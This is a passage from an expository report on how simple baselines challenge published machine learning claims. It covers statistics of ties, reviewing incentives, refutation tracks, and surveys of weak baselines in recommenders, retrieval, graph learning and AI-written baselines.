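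### No significant difference is not a tie

Suppose an elaborate method scores 82 and a simple one scores 80, and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.12 points

and the 95% interval for the gap is

2 ± 1.96 × 2.12, or about −2.2 to 6.2 points

The interval includes 0, so the gap isn't statistically significant. But it also includes a 6-point advantage for the elaborate method, which could matter a great deal. The test is too small to support a claim that the two methods "perform the same."

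To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. If the limit is one percentage point and the observed difference is zero, each score needs a standard error of about 0.36 points. At 80% accuracy, that takes roughly 12,000 test questions, whereas 700 questions give a standard error of 1.5 points. Researchers often need fewer than 12,000 if they compare the two methods question by question.

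Brigato and colleagues overstate their result. They compared six models across 14 datasets, got a p-value of 0.95, and concluded that "there is actually no real champion". But a high p-value can't show that no model is best. In their pairwise tests, a model had to win on at least 11 of the 14 datasets to count as significantly better. A model that was truly better on 70% of such datasets would reach that threshold only about 36% of the time, so the test would usually miss it. Their results do support the weaker claim that the existing evidence doesn't identify a best model.

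In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) trained a plain Transformer and found that its errors on GIFT-Eval were statistically indistinguishable from those of three leading models. They calculated a 95% interval for the ratio of its error to each of theirs, and every interval included 1. This doesn't establish a tie, but the upper end of each interval shows how much worse the plain model might be, so readers can decide whether it is close enough.

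### Gains that survived

Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, states that a non-significant difference is not evidence of equivalence. The study examines methods that use language models to classify texts in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Podstawski took the best results for these methods on 24 tasks from three recent studies and ran four baselines that need little compute on the same data.

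The most successful baseline was Correct & Smooth. It makes a first prediction from word frequencies, adjusts it using the errors on nearby texts with known labels, and then makes the predictions for linked texts more alike. It trailed the best language-model method by a median of 2.3 points and was no more than 3 points behind on 15 of the 24 tasks.

Several published gains still survived. Of the 22 tasks on which Podstawski could run a significance test, the language-model method was significantly better on 12 and significantly worse on one. The remaining nine are undecided. Some of the results also show that significance and size are different things:

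| Task | Best language-model method | Cheap baseline | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, larger training set | 71.2% | 60.6% (Correct & Smooth) | Yes |
| Texas | 89.1% | 81.1% (word frequencies shared between linked texts) | No |
| Computer, smaller training set | 89.5% | 88.0% (Correct & Smooth) | Yes |
| Amazon | 52.3% | 55.9% (Correct & Smooth) | Yes |

The 8-point gap on Texas was not significant because the baseline's accuracy varied widely between runs, while the 1.5-point gap on Computer was significant because each method's accuracy barely changed. These tests mostly measure variation between training runs, and a new sample of texts could add more variation.

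Podstawski also read the code behind several papers and found a possible error in one where Petkar and colleagues questioned a popular benchmark. They had reported that models given only the texts from a citation network called Cora scored about 29%, and concluded that the links alone were enough for the task. Their published code took the texts from one file and the labels from another that listed the papers in a different order. A simple word-frequency classifier scored 29.1% when Podstawski reproduced this mismatch and 80.9% when the files were aligned. Podstawski could not confirm that this code had produced the published result, but the case shows why surprisingly low scores need as much checking as surprisingly high ones.

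### The best of ten baselines

Researchers often run several simple baselines and report the best. If they choose the best by its score on the test data, luck inflates that score. Suppose ten baselines are equally good and their scores vary independently around the same true level. On average, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above that level. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, luck alone adds about 2.3 points, enough to close the 2-point gap in the earlier example.

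The gain is smaller if the baselines tend to get the same questions right. A correlation of 0.75 between their scores would halve it. Podstawski measured a related effect by using the test data instead of the validation data to choose the settings of three models. This raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average and by 0.9 at most.

Zeng and colleagues compared the best of their three linear models with the best Transformer, separately for each dataset and forecast length. This exaggerated some of the margins. For exchange rates 720 days ahead, they reported a 46% improvement, based on DLinear, while NLinear's improvement was 14%. The overall result didn't depend on picking the best linear model each time, because NLinear alone had a lower error than FEDformer in all 36 comparisons.

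Someone who wants to use one simple method everywhere needs to know how well that method does on all the tests, not how well the best of several does on each. Podstawski therefore reports each baseline separately across all the tasks. But the study's language-model results are the highest that each paper reported, which probably favours the elaborate methods a little.

### Simple to describe

A method that is simple to describe can still require a lot of computation. Wen and colleagues call their Transformer generic, and its design is simpler than several rivals', but they trained it on about 230 billion observations from 132 datasets, plus 14 million artificial or mixed series. They are open about this, and their main finding is that better data helped more than a larger model. The result is evidence that a special design is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that large-scale training is unnecessary.

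A simple baseline can also require more tuning than it appears to. Podstawski tried 50 combinations of settings for every run of every baseline, or about 27,600 trials in all. Each trial took little compute, but a user who ran the baselines once with default settings might get worse results. One of the four baselines also depends on a large pretrained network to turn texts into numbers. Ordinary training in DomainBed also needed a larger network to beat the older published scores.

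The linear forecasting models are simple in both senses. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tests, DLinear had about 140,000 parameters and made a forecast in 0.4 milliseconds, while FEDformer had 21 million parameters and took 40 milliseconds. Whether a model's training matters depends on the user. Someone who downloads a pretrained model doesn't have to train it, but a researcher who wants to know why it works has to take the training into account.

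### Checks for readers

- Did every method have the same data and labels, and could each choose its settings and input length on held-out data?
- Did the researchers choose the simple baseline before they saw the test scores?
- If they report a tie, how large a difference does the confidence interval still allow?
- Does a trivial predictor do almost as well on some of the datasets?
- Does the title claim more than the datasets and the competing methods can support?
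- How much pretraining and tuning does the simple method need?

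## How do reviewers, conferences and citations reward this work?

Peer reviewers could run checks like these before a conference publishes a paper. They also decide whether showing that a simple method performs as well as elaborate ones counts as a contribution. Researchers who show this may get a publication, citations, a prize or influence over what others work on, and they can get any one of these without the others.

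### "This method is too simple"

ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which handles reviewing for the main conferences on language processing, warns its reviewers about common complaints that are often poor grounds for rejection. A simple-baseline paper could attract several of them:

| Complaint | ARR's answer |
|---|---|
| The method is too simple | The goal is to solve the problem, and simpler solutions are less brittle and easier to use |
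| The results are not novel | Name the earlier work; reimplementations and analyses deserve a fair hearing |
| The results don't beat the best existing ones | A record score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a contribution |
| The results are negative | Researchers need to know when something fails that they could have expected to work |
| The results are not surprising | A finding can seem obvious in retrospect even if nobody had tested it |
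| The paper needs another experiment | A paper needs only enough evidence for the claim it makes |

ARR adds that such complaints can point to real problems. For example, a request for another experiment is reasonable if a simple-baseline paper claims too much. A reviewer of Zeng and colleagues' forecasting paper could fairly have asked for more varied data or a narrower title.

The organizers of EMNLP gave reviewers similar advice in 2020, writing that a simple method outperforming more complex ones is often an important finding. This advice helps researchers whose simple method wins, but many simple-baseline papers report only a near tie.

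These warnings suggest that the complaints are common, but don't show how common. *LAZYREVIEW* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 684 ARR reviews from 2022. GPT-4 picked out 1,776 passages that might contain one of the complaints, and experts labelled 500 of them. Requests for extra experiments were the most common, followed by complaints about novelty and about language errors. "Too simple" was one of the 16 labels for poor complaints, but not among the top three. Because GPT-4 selected the passages, the counts don't show what share of all reviews contain such a complaint.

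The labels are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two experienced reviewers scored only 0.31 using ARR's own descriptions. They scored 0.52 on a new set of passages after the researchers improved the descriptions and added examples.

In one passage labelled "too simple", a reviewer wrote that a proposed method amounted to changing a temperature setting, which researchers usually treat as a hyperparameter. The reviewer did not object to the paper's content but doubted that it was enough for a long paper. A reviewer could have said much the same about temperature scaling, which is now a standard calibration method.

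*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Purkayastha, Wan and colleagues, 2026) labelled 100 complete reviews, half of them from EMNLP 2024. The most common poor criticisms were again requests for extra experiments and suggestions that the researchers should have done something different. Some reviewers called methods too simple, but less often.

At the ACL conference in 2023, reviewers' poor objections of all these kinds made up 24.3% of the problems that authors reported with their reviews. That is a share of reported problems, not of reviews, and authors are not neutral judges of their reviewers.

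Reviewers may improve their reviews more when individual mistakes are pointed out than when they only have general guidelines. In an experiment in *LAZYREVIEW*, one group of reviewers rewrote reviews using ARR's guidelines, and another group also saw labels on the problematic passages. Evaluators rated the second group's reviews as more comprehensive and more useful to authors. The experiment didn't test whether the rewrites would have changed decisions. Programs that construct simple baselines automatically may also help reviewers.

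### The papers nobody sees

Several of the best-known simple-baseline papers appeared at ICLR and ICML, which are, with NeurIPS, the leading general machine learning conferences. Hendrycks and Gimpel published the maximum softmax probability baseline at ICLR in 2017, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed at ICLR in 2021, and Wu and colleagues published AxBench at ICML in 2025.

These cases show that reviewers can accept such work, but they are a biased sample. If reviewers rejected 90 of 100 simple-baseline papers and the other ten became well known, someone who looked only at those ten would conclude that reviewers welcome this kind of paper. A better study would compare simple-baseline papers with papers of similar quality that propose new methods, across all submissions, including rejected ones. ICLR makes such a study possible because it also publishes reviews of many rejected papers,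 though judging which papers are of similar quality would be difficult.

Much of the evidence on rejection is anecdotal. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) argues that papers criticizing earlier work have a harder time in review, because reviewers who don't care about the earlier work are unlikely to find a criticism of it compelling, and reviewers with ties to it may oppose the paper. In one of its examples, a researcher named Kirsch chose the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) because it explicitly invites reproducibility studies, and still had to argue forcefully against indifferent reviewers.

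Some researchers don't submit their criticism. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a case in which a new optimizer seemed to beat a standard one, which the new optimizer's inventors had tuned badly. The researcher who discovered this said publicly that the field would not value a paper about it, and reported it only on Twitter. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, and that others involved might tell these stories differently. Researchers do sometimes write full papers about this problem, as Wen and colleagues did, but that study compared many optimizers instead of correcting a single claim.

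### What counts as a merit

Researchers have long suspected that the field rewards higher scores more than understanding. Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018) argued in *Winner's Curse?* that empirical rigour had not kept pace with progress, partly because researchers concentrate on "wins" over earlier methods. They recommended that researchers tune their baselines as well as their own methods and report at least one negative result.

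Lipton and Steinhardt made a similar diagnosis in the same year, blaming a shortage of experienced reviewers and poor incentives, among other causes. They imagined two papers that report the same improvement. One presents a single simple idea and two negative results, and the other combines three ideas without testing them separately. They thought reviewers should prefer the first, because readers learn from it what caused the improvement.

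In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined the merits claimed in 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and novelty in 77%. A researcher who reports that an old method ties with newer ones can't easily claim either. But the study covered only highly cited papers, and less cited ones may claim these merits just as often, so it can't show that claiming them leads to more citations.

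The organizers of a reproducibility challenge write in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) that the usual emphasis on novelty doesn't easily reward work that neither proposes a new design nor beats a record. Under NeurIPS's 2026 reviewer guidelines, however, a paper can be original without a new method, and new insights from evaluating existing methods are "equally valuable".

In April 2026, NeurIPS (2026) also introduced a "Negative Results" category for papers in its main track. Such a paper has to contradict a popular belief, change how researchers approach an important question, and explain the failure instead of only reporting it. It doesn't have to offer a solution.

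These requirements suit some simple-baseline papers better than others. The first researchers to show that a keyword filter passes a test of unlearning could call the result surprising. Someone who later found the same flaw in another test might have an equally useful result, but it would be less surprising. An ARR reviewer, by contrast, should not reject a paper just because its results are unsurprising. Researchers submitting to NeurIPS must also choose a category in advance and can't change it later, so a careful comparison might do better in the general category.

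### Cited for a score or for a conclusion?

A paper that introduces the first baseline for a problem gets cited whenever somebody runs that baseline. For example, researchers who propose a new detector of unfamiliar inputs often compare it with maximum softmax probability and cite Hendrycks and Gimpel. These citations show that the baseline is useful for comparison, but not that anybody has changed their mind about elaborate methods.

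Researchers cite DomainBed when they use its datasets, follow its rules for choosing hyperparameters, or refer to its finding about ordinary training. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) repeats the finding that no existing algorithm significantly outperforms properly tuned ordinary training. It gives this as a reason to develop new algorithms and proposes one.

That is a reasonable response, since a tie with ordinary training doesn't mean ordinary training works well on new domains. But it shows that researchers can accept a correction and keep producing the kind of method it criticized, so many citations for a conclusion don't prove that the field has changed direction.

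The same citation can also serve both purposes. Jørgensen and Hansen cite AxBench for its negative conclusion about sparse autoencoders, which they partly dispute, and use its LoRA score as a comparison for their own method. Separating these uses would require reading the citing passages, because a total citation count combines them.

Criticism may also get far fewer citations than the work it criticizes. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, a 2019 article in the online journal *Distill*, had 2% as many citations as the paper it responded to. Schaeffer and colleagues, who give this example, attribute the gap to the journal's lower visibility. A single example can't establish that, because a paper with a new theory will probably attract more citations than a reply to it, wherever the reply appears.

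Without formal corrections, readers can also miss that a paper's results are disputed. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers, had nearly 14,000 citations when Schaeffer and colleagues wrote about it. One of its two inventors had said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers had to piece this together from scattered online comments.

### Prizes on both sides

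Conferences have given awards to papers that correct earlier work. Athalye and colleagues won a best paper award at ICML 2018 for a paper on obfuscated gradients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, which won an award at NeurIPS 2021, re-examined more than 16 prominent publications about programs that learn by trial and error. It found that many of the algorithms were not the improvements researchers had claimed.

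Both papers covered many earlier results, so the awards are weak evidence about how committees would treat a paper that uses one simple baseline to correct one method.

Committees have also honoured papers whose claims later looked doubtful next to a simple baseline. One of ICML's outstanding papers in 2022 claimed that a method for condensing training data could produce models that were both accurate and private. Nicholas Carlini and two co-workers replied, as Schaeffer and colleagues recount, that the method offered no more privacy than a naive baseline and that a standard method was better. The best paper at EMNLP 2024, which Maini and Suri criticized, is a similar case. Prizes can therefore add to the influence of weak comparisons as well as corrections.

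Researchers can also present negative results at specialized workshops, such as "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" and "Insights from Negative Results in NLP", but these usually carry less prestige than a main conference.

### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a separate track for criticism of published work. Reviewers would judge whether a criticism is correct, addresses a central claim, matters to the field and helps improve later research. The criticized researchers would take part in the review, and the conference would link an accepted criticism to the original paper.

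"Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a 'Refutations and Critiques' Track" uses that name because a result can be reproducible and still support a misleading conclusion. Simple-baseline papers often address such results, so a track limited to reproducibility might not suit them.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the main tracks sometimes publish important corrections, but think that general reviewing rules put such papers at a disadvantage. They want reviewers to reject complaints about minor details, to address the concern that the track would encourage petty or hostile submissions.

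Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention researchers who criticized a defence against adversarial examples, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. If the criticized researchers took part in the review, they might catch such errors before publication. But they would also have a reason to resist valid criticism, so the other reviewers would still have to judge the dispute independently.

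The proposal appeared at NeurIPS 2025, in a new track for position papers. NeurIPS accepted 40 of the 496 papers it fully considered for that track, or about 8%. Publishing the proposal did not commit the conference to adopting it.

### What conferences had adopted by late 2026

NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) an official track at its December 2026 meeting in Sydney and calls this an experiment (NeurIPS, 2026). Joelle Pineau started the challenge at ICLR in 2018 by inviting researchers to try to reproduce published results. The organizers now also welcome studies that test a claim in new settings or compare a group of related papers, and they value failures to reproduce a result as highly as confirmations.

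TMLR must first accept a paper, and a committee then decides whether it suits the track. Researchers can present the paper at the conference, but NeurIPS says it does not become part of the conference proceedings. This gives reproducibility work more visibility, though not quite the status of a main-track paper.

A simple-baseline paper could now go to several parts of NeurIPS:

| Route | Suitable kind of paper | Main difficulty |
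|---|---|---|
| Main track, general | New insights from comparing existing methods | Competes with papers that propose new methods |
| Main track, negative results | An explained result that contradicts a popular belief | The result must be surprising |
| Evaluations and datasets | A criticism of a benchmark or a way of testing | The main contribution must concern evaluation |
| Reproducibility | A test of specific published claims | TMLR must accept the paper first |
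| Position papers | An argument that a field should change its practices | The paper needs a broader argument than one comparison |

These routes provide part of what Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. The rules for negative results and reproducibility recognize work that a demand for novelty might exclude. But neither announcement includes the two most distinctive parts of the proposal, a formal link from the criticized paper and a special role for the criticized researchers.

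ICML invites position papers and handles them separately from its main track. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by program chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, announces measures against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. The measures could discourage minor variants of elaborate methods, which would leave fewer claims to correct. They could also affect researchers who publish the same simple baseline on one dataset after another.

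ICLR lets people comment publicly on submissions during review. Schaeffer and colleagues consider such comments too hard to find and too weak to correct the record, partly because no independent expert checks them. ICLR also has a track for peer-reviewed blog posts, where Maini and Suri published their criticism of the EMNLP prize winner.

### Forums and laboratory blogs

The review data above come from language-processing conferences, and most of Schaeffer and colleagues' examples come from general machine learning. Neither source measures how AI safety researchers reward simple-baseline papers. Safety research also often appears on forums and company blogs, which have no acceptance rates, and citation counts may miss much of a post's influence.

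One sign of influence is a change in what people work on. The clearest example among the safety cases is Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which announced in an informal report by Smith and colleagues that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This had a larger practical effect than many conference papers do, but the team was responding to its own experiments, so it doesn't show that a laboratory would change its priorities as readily after criticism from outsiders.

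Researchers who publish informally can report a tie or a failure quickly, without having to persuade reviewers that it is novel. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, explained in a blog post why they changed their minds about sparse autoencoders.

The disadvantage of publishing a criticism informally is that readers may have no independent review to rely on. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that a debate on social media can depend more on a critic's following than on the evidence, and that it leaves out people who don't use the same platform. Informally published claims for elaborate methods have the same problems. But if the original claim was peer-reviewed, its defenders can point to that review and dismiss a criticism that hasn't been reviewed.

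## How often do simple baselines overturn published claims, and do the corrections last?

A single simple-baseline paper can't show how common inflated claims are, because researchers usually pick a target that already looks doubtful. Some groups have instead collected all the relevant papers from certain conferences and years. The failure rates they found range from about one in six to more than nine in ten, depending largely on what they counted.

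### Neural recommenders

For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed neural networks for recommender systems, which predict the products, films or articles a user will want. After asking the inventors for any missing code or data, they could reproduce seven. When they reran those experiments with older methods added, six of the seven networks did not consistently beat simple methods. The seventh did, but it didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

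One of the older methods, ItemKNN, recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen. If the data record only whether a user chose an item, the similarity of items A and B is

similarity = (users who chose both) / (√(users who chose A) × √(users who chose B) + h)

Suppose four users chose A, nine chose B, and three chose both. If h is 0, the similarity is 3/(2 × 3) = 0.5. Two items chosen only by the same single user get 1/(1 × 1) = 1, a perfect match. If h is 6, the similarities become 3/(6 + 6) = 0.25 and 1/(1 + 6) ≈ 0.14, which is more sensible because A and B share more users.

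The inventors of a network called CMN had compared it with a version of ItemKNN that lacked h. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned h and the other settings. This table shows how often an item that a user had really chosen, but that the researchers had hidden, appeared among the top five recommendations:

| Method | CiteULike-a | Pinterest | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items for everybody | 18.0% | 16.7% | 54.3% |
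| ItemKNN | 81.2% | 69.7% | 38.2% |
| Random walk between users and items | 82.3% | 70.2% | 35.1% |
| CMN | 80.7% | 68.7% | 42.0% |

On the first two datasets, CMN lost by less than two points. On Epinions, it beat the other personalized methods but did much worse than a trivial predictor that CMN's inventors had not included in their comparison.

In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) extended the survey to 26 papers, of which they could reproduce 12. Simple methods such as ItemKNN outperformed eight of the 12 networks. When the researchers added older machine-learning methods, such as linear models, to the comparison, only one network was clearly better, and only on one dataset.

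The researchers tried 50 combinations of settings for each older method but used the published settings for all but one of the networks. That is reasonable, since the networks' inventors had chosen those settings for the same data, though a new search might have helped some networks. The researchers also compared each network with up to 13 older methods, which made it more likely that an older method would beat it by chance.

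### Text retrieval, ten years apart

Text retrieval researchers try to rank documents by how well they answer a query. They often score a ranking by its average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the relevant documents are nearer the top. Many use test collections from TREC, an annual evaluation in which research groups submit their systems' results.

*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) compiled a decade of published results on these collections. Dozens of papers reported gains, but there was little evidence that retrieval had improved overall. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, the same group's short version covering 108 papers, describes a test of Terrier, a free search program. On one collection, it beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. There were exceptions, such as one web-search task where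 scores kept rising.

The gains from two techniques may not add up when the techniques are combined. For example, if each raises a basic system's score from 0.20 to 0.24 by correcting the same weakness, using both may still give 0.24 instead of 0.28. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) applied nine newer techniques to 71 TREC entries. The techniques often improved weak systems but almost never improved strong ones, and they made many strong ones worse.

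A decade after Armstrong's survey, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, collected 109 papers that used the same 2004 TREC collection. In a third of them, the baseline scored below the median 2004 entry. In 60%, even the best result scored below RM3 with default settings, an older method that adds related words to the query. The highest score in the papers dated from 2009.

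Yang and colleagues then added five neural networks to a well-tuned RM3. Four brought no significant improvement. The fifth, DRMM, raised average precision from 0.299 to 0.313 in one version of the test and from 0.303 to 0.315 in another. These gains were about half the size of the one its inventors had reported over a weaker baseline, from 0.255 to 0.279. The networks had little training data in these tests, and Yang and colleagues don't dispute that such methods work well with more.

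Similar problems occur in many other fields. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, classified the faults described in 107 critical surveys. Some faults affect a comparison on a single benchmark:

- Different implementations of the same method or metric
- Errors in the test data
- Choosing models by repeatedly checking them on the same test data
- Inadequate baselines

Other faults concern whether progress on one benchmark carries over to other problems. Liao and colleagues list strong simple baselines in eight areas, including graph learning, clinical prediction and reconstructing three-dimensional shapes. They also report that reusing the same test data for a decade, a suspected fault, had caused little or no overfitting on several popular benchmarks. Because they selected papers that criticized earlier work, their survey shows that faults appear in many areas but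 not how often they occur.

### Baselines written by a language model

In most of these surveys, researchers had to find or build the baselines themselves. Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this work. They chose 36 prediction tasks from articles published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals between January 2024 and September 2026. Each article proposed a deep-learning method, such as one for predicting whether a drug binds to a protein.

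Claude Opus 5 received the training data, the test inputs without their answers, and a task description. It wrote one program, which had a 30-minute time limit and could not use a graphics processor, the internet or pretrained networks. Ellington and colleagues repeated this five times per task and took the median score.

The median recovered share across the tasks was 95.5%, and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, Claude's baseline matched or beat the published method. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but doesn't change the median.

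Many of these baselines weren't simple. The instructions asked for "a reasonable baseline model" and allowed neural networks. Of the 157 successful programs, 85 used gradient-boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a software library mainly for neural networks. So the results show that a short run of fairly standard modelling can recover most of a published gain, but not that a trivial or old method can.

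A baseline with a high recovered share can also have a much larger error than the published method, as Friedman pointed out to Hand. On a task about the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor had an error of 11.2 and the published method 0.25. A baseline with a recovered share of 95.5% would have an error of about 0.75, three times that of the published method. On a task about solubility, the errors were only 1.10 and 0.95, so a change of 0.015 in the baseline's error would move its recovered share by ten percentage points.

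The recovered share was below 50% on six tasks, all of which used raw sequences, molecular structures or atomic coordinates instead of a table of measurements. Specialized networks may therefore be more useful for such data, but several other tasks with similar inputs had a recovered share near 100%.

The task descriptions stated the published score in at least 23 cases. Knowing the score doesn't reveal the test answers, and an audit found no program in the main experiment that used the score. More seriously, a description could pass on the original researchers' modelling decisions. For a task about predicting finger forces from recordings of nerve signals to the muscles, Claude's description specified training a separate model for each person and direction of movement. The recovered share was 101% with this description and 15% in another experiment without it.

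Claude might also have seen the articles or data during training. Ellington and colleagues removed parts of the supplied information on nine tasks to test how much Claude relied on it. The median recovered share was 88% with the full article and all the data, 82% without any text from the article, 62% with the abstract and a tenth of the training data, and 17% with the abstract and no training data. Most of the performance therefore came from learning from the data rather than remembering answers.

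Reviewers could use such baselines to decide which claims need a closer look. They would still need to test close results more carefully, because Ellington and colleagues compared Claude's scores with published ones instead of rerunning the original methods. For 13 tasks, they also compared a score from one split of the data with a published score based on several.

### Gene perturbation and code evolution

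In biology, a trivial predictor can get a high score. On one of the 36 tasks, predicting how chemicals affect gene activity, the trivial predictor's output had a correlation of 0.86 with the measurements, compared with 0.97 for the published method.

In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders studied the related problem of predicting what happens in a cell when researchers alter the activity of particular genes. According to Ellington and colleagues' summary of the study, none of the five foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of data) or two other deep-learning models tested outperformed simple baselines. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues wrote in their title that deep learning does "not yet" do so, which leaves open the possibility that better models will.

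Code evolution is a newer example. A language model repeatedly modifies computer programs, and an elaborate system decides which ones to develop further. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tried two simpler procedures. The first asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully, asks for another batch, and repeats this a few times. The table shows how often each procedure matched or beat an elaborate system with a similar budget:

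| Problems | Elaborate system | Independent programs | Successive batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten optimization problems | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the baselines match or outperform existing methods in every area, but this depends on choosing the better of the two procedures. Independent programs did worse on five of the mathematical problems and eight of the competitions. Two of the mathematical comparisons were ties for both procedures, and ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. The results support the title's claim that the simple procedures are competitive, but not that they are better.

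Another experiment helps explain why the methods performed so similarly. On one mathematical problem, where lower is better, all of them had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that a program could search a larger class of functions. ShinkaEvolve and both simple procedures all reached 0.3482, a much larger improvement than any search method had achieved with the old formulation. Expert advice in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found a known good solution to a circle-packing problem in all three runs with the advice, but in only one of three without it.

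They also looked at systems that search for the best way to combine several calls to a language model. The combinations these systems chose were over ten points less accurate on a new mathematics contest than on the one used to select them. A plain majority vote lost only about five points and did better than all of them on the new contest. Voting was also hard to beat in the debate experiments by Choi and colleagues.

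A mathematical discovery remains valid even if a simpler search could have found it. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that weak comparisons went unnoticed partly because inventors presented search methods together with their discoveries, and impressive discoveries seemed to be evidence for the method. Elaborate systems may also do better with more resources. Google's AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593 spheres for a problem on which both simple procedures reached 438, though it probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance.

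### Did later researchers use better baselines?

Researchers in text retrieval noticed Armstrong's survey. Kharazmi and colleagues found 76 papers that cited it by July 2015 and credited it with encouraging workshops on more rigorous testing. To see whether practice had changed, they examined seven papers from 2011 and 2012 on making search results more varied. They divided the range of TREC scores into three equal bands and found 44% of the papers' baselines in the bottom band and none in the top. Seven papers are a small sample, and three of them appeared only two years after the survey. Yang's larger collection also includes papers from before 2009, but its newer papers showed no clear upward trend in scores.

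The graphs in Armstrong's survey compared results for short queries with the best TREC scores, which usually came from systems given longer descriptions of what the user wanted. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared only results for short queries, they found that published systems had beaten the best TREC score more than once, and on some collections most of them had. Yet later papers sometimes overstated the survey's findings, citing it as showing that retrieval had not improved at all. The criticism of weak baselines held up better than the claim that progress had stopped.

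A correction can be right when published but soon become outdated. In December 2018 Jimmy Lin, a co-author of Yang's study, criticized the "neural hype" in text retrieval. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) describes a replication in which most neural methods again failed to beat keyword search with limited training data. But Lin withdrew his criticism a year after making it, in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), which appeared in a journal issue dated December 2019. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues write that Lin acknowledged progress with Transformers but still found comparisons with weak baselines. Forecasting research followed a similar course after Zeng and colleagues criticized early Transformers in that field.

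The most recent evidence comes from graph machine learning, in which programs make predictions about networks such as linked web pages. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than one that another paper had already published for the same method.

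Only 16.8% of the individual results had this problem, however. The two figures are compatible because a paper with many results has many chances to include a poor one. If each result independently had a 16.8% chance of being too low, a paper with six results would include at least one about 67% of the time:

1 − 0.832⁶ = 0.67

Some of the gaps may not be the researchers' fault. Ritzert compares each result with the best earlier score for that method, and the best of many scores is partly due to luck. He doesn't correct for making thousands of comparisons, and if neither paper reports how much its results vary, he treats any difference as significant. Methods with the same name can also differ in design. In a check of ten papers, the extraction was 99.2% precise but found only 63.9% of eligible results.

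The gaps were often large, though. In 38.5% of the cases where a better score was known, using that score would have at least halved the method's distance from the best result on the dataset. Gaps were less common on a group of benchmarks with a public leaderboard. This fits the proposal by Armstrong and colleagues, who created a shared database of retrieval results in 2009, but other differences between the benchmarks could also explain it.

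Researchers also keep using benchmarks after others have criticized them. By 2023, critics had pointed out problems such as small size and leaked test data in a group of older graph datasets that includes Cornell and Texas, and had proposed replacements. Yet among 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five common groups of benchmarks, 42.4% still used these older datasets, and their use had grown. A blind baseline for these datasets is a plain neural network that ignores the links in the graph. In 57.3% of the papers that reported results on Cornell, the best known score for this baseline was higher than the score of every method in the paper that used the links.

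These surveys don't show why researchers used weak baselines. Some may not have known about the better scores, while others may have run the same method with worse settings. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues note that two effective graph-based recommenders remained almost unknown even though they appeared at leading conferences. To measure directly whether a correction lasts, researchers would have to check whether each paper that cites the original claim mentions the correction and uses the stronger baseline.

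### Why these rates can't tell us how many claims are inflated

The recommender surveys tested only papers with usable code and data. In the larger one, older methods beat 11 of the 12 networks that the researchers could test (92%), but the other 14 papers went untested, so the rate for all 26 could be between 42% and 96%. Researchers who share their code may also be more careful than those who don't, so the tested papers aren't a reliable guide to the others.

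The studies also count different things. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues count a network that fails to beat older methods consistently, Yang and colleagues count a baseline below the median of old TREC entries, and Ritzert counts a score below the best one already published. A paper's main claim can still be true in any of these cases. A paper can include one badly tuned baseline and still beat all the others fairly. DRMM's gain was real, but about half as large with a stronger baseline.

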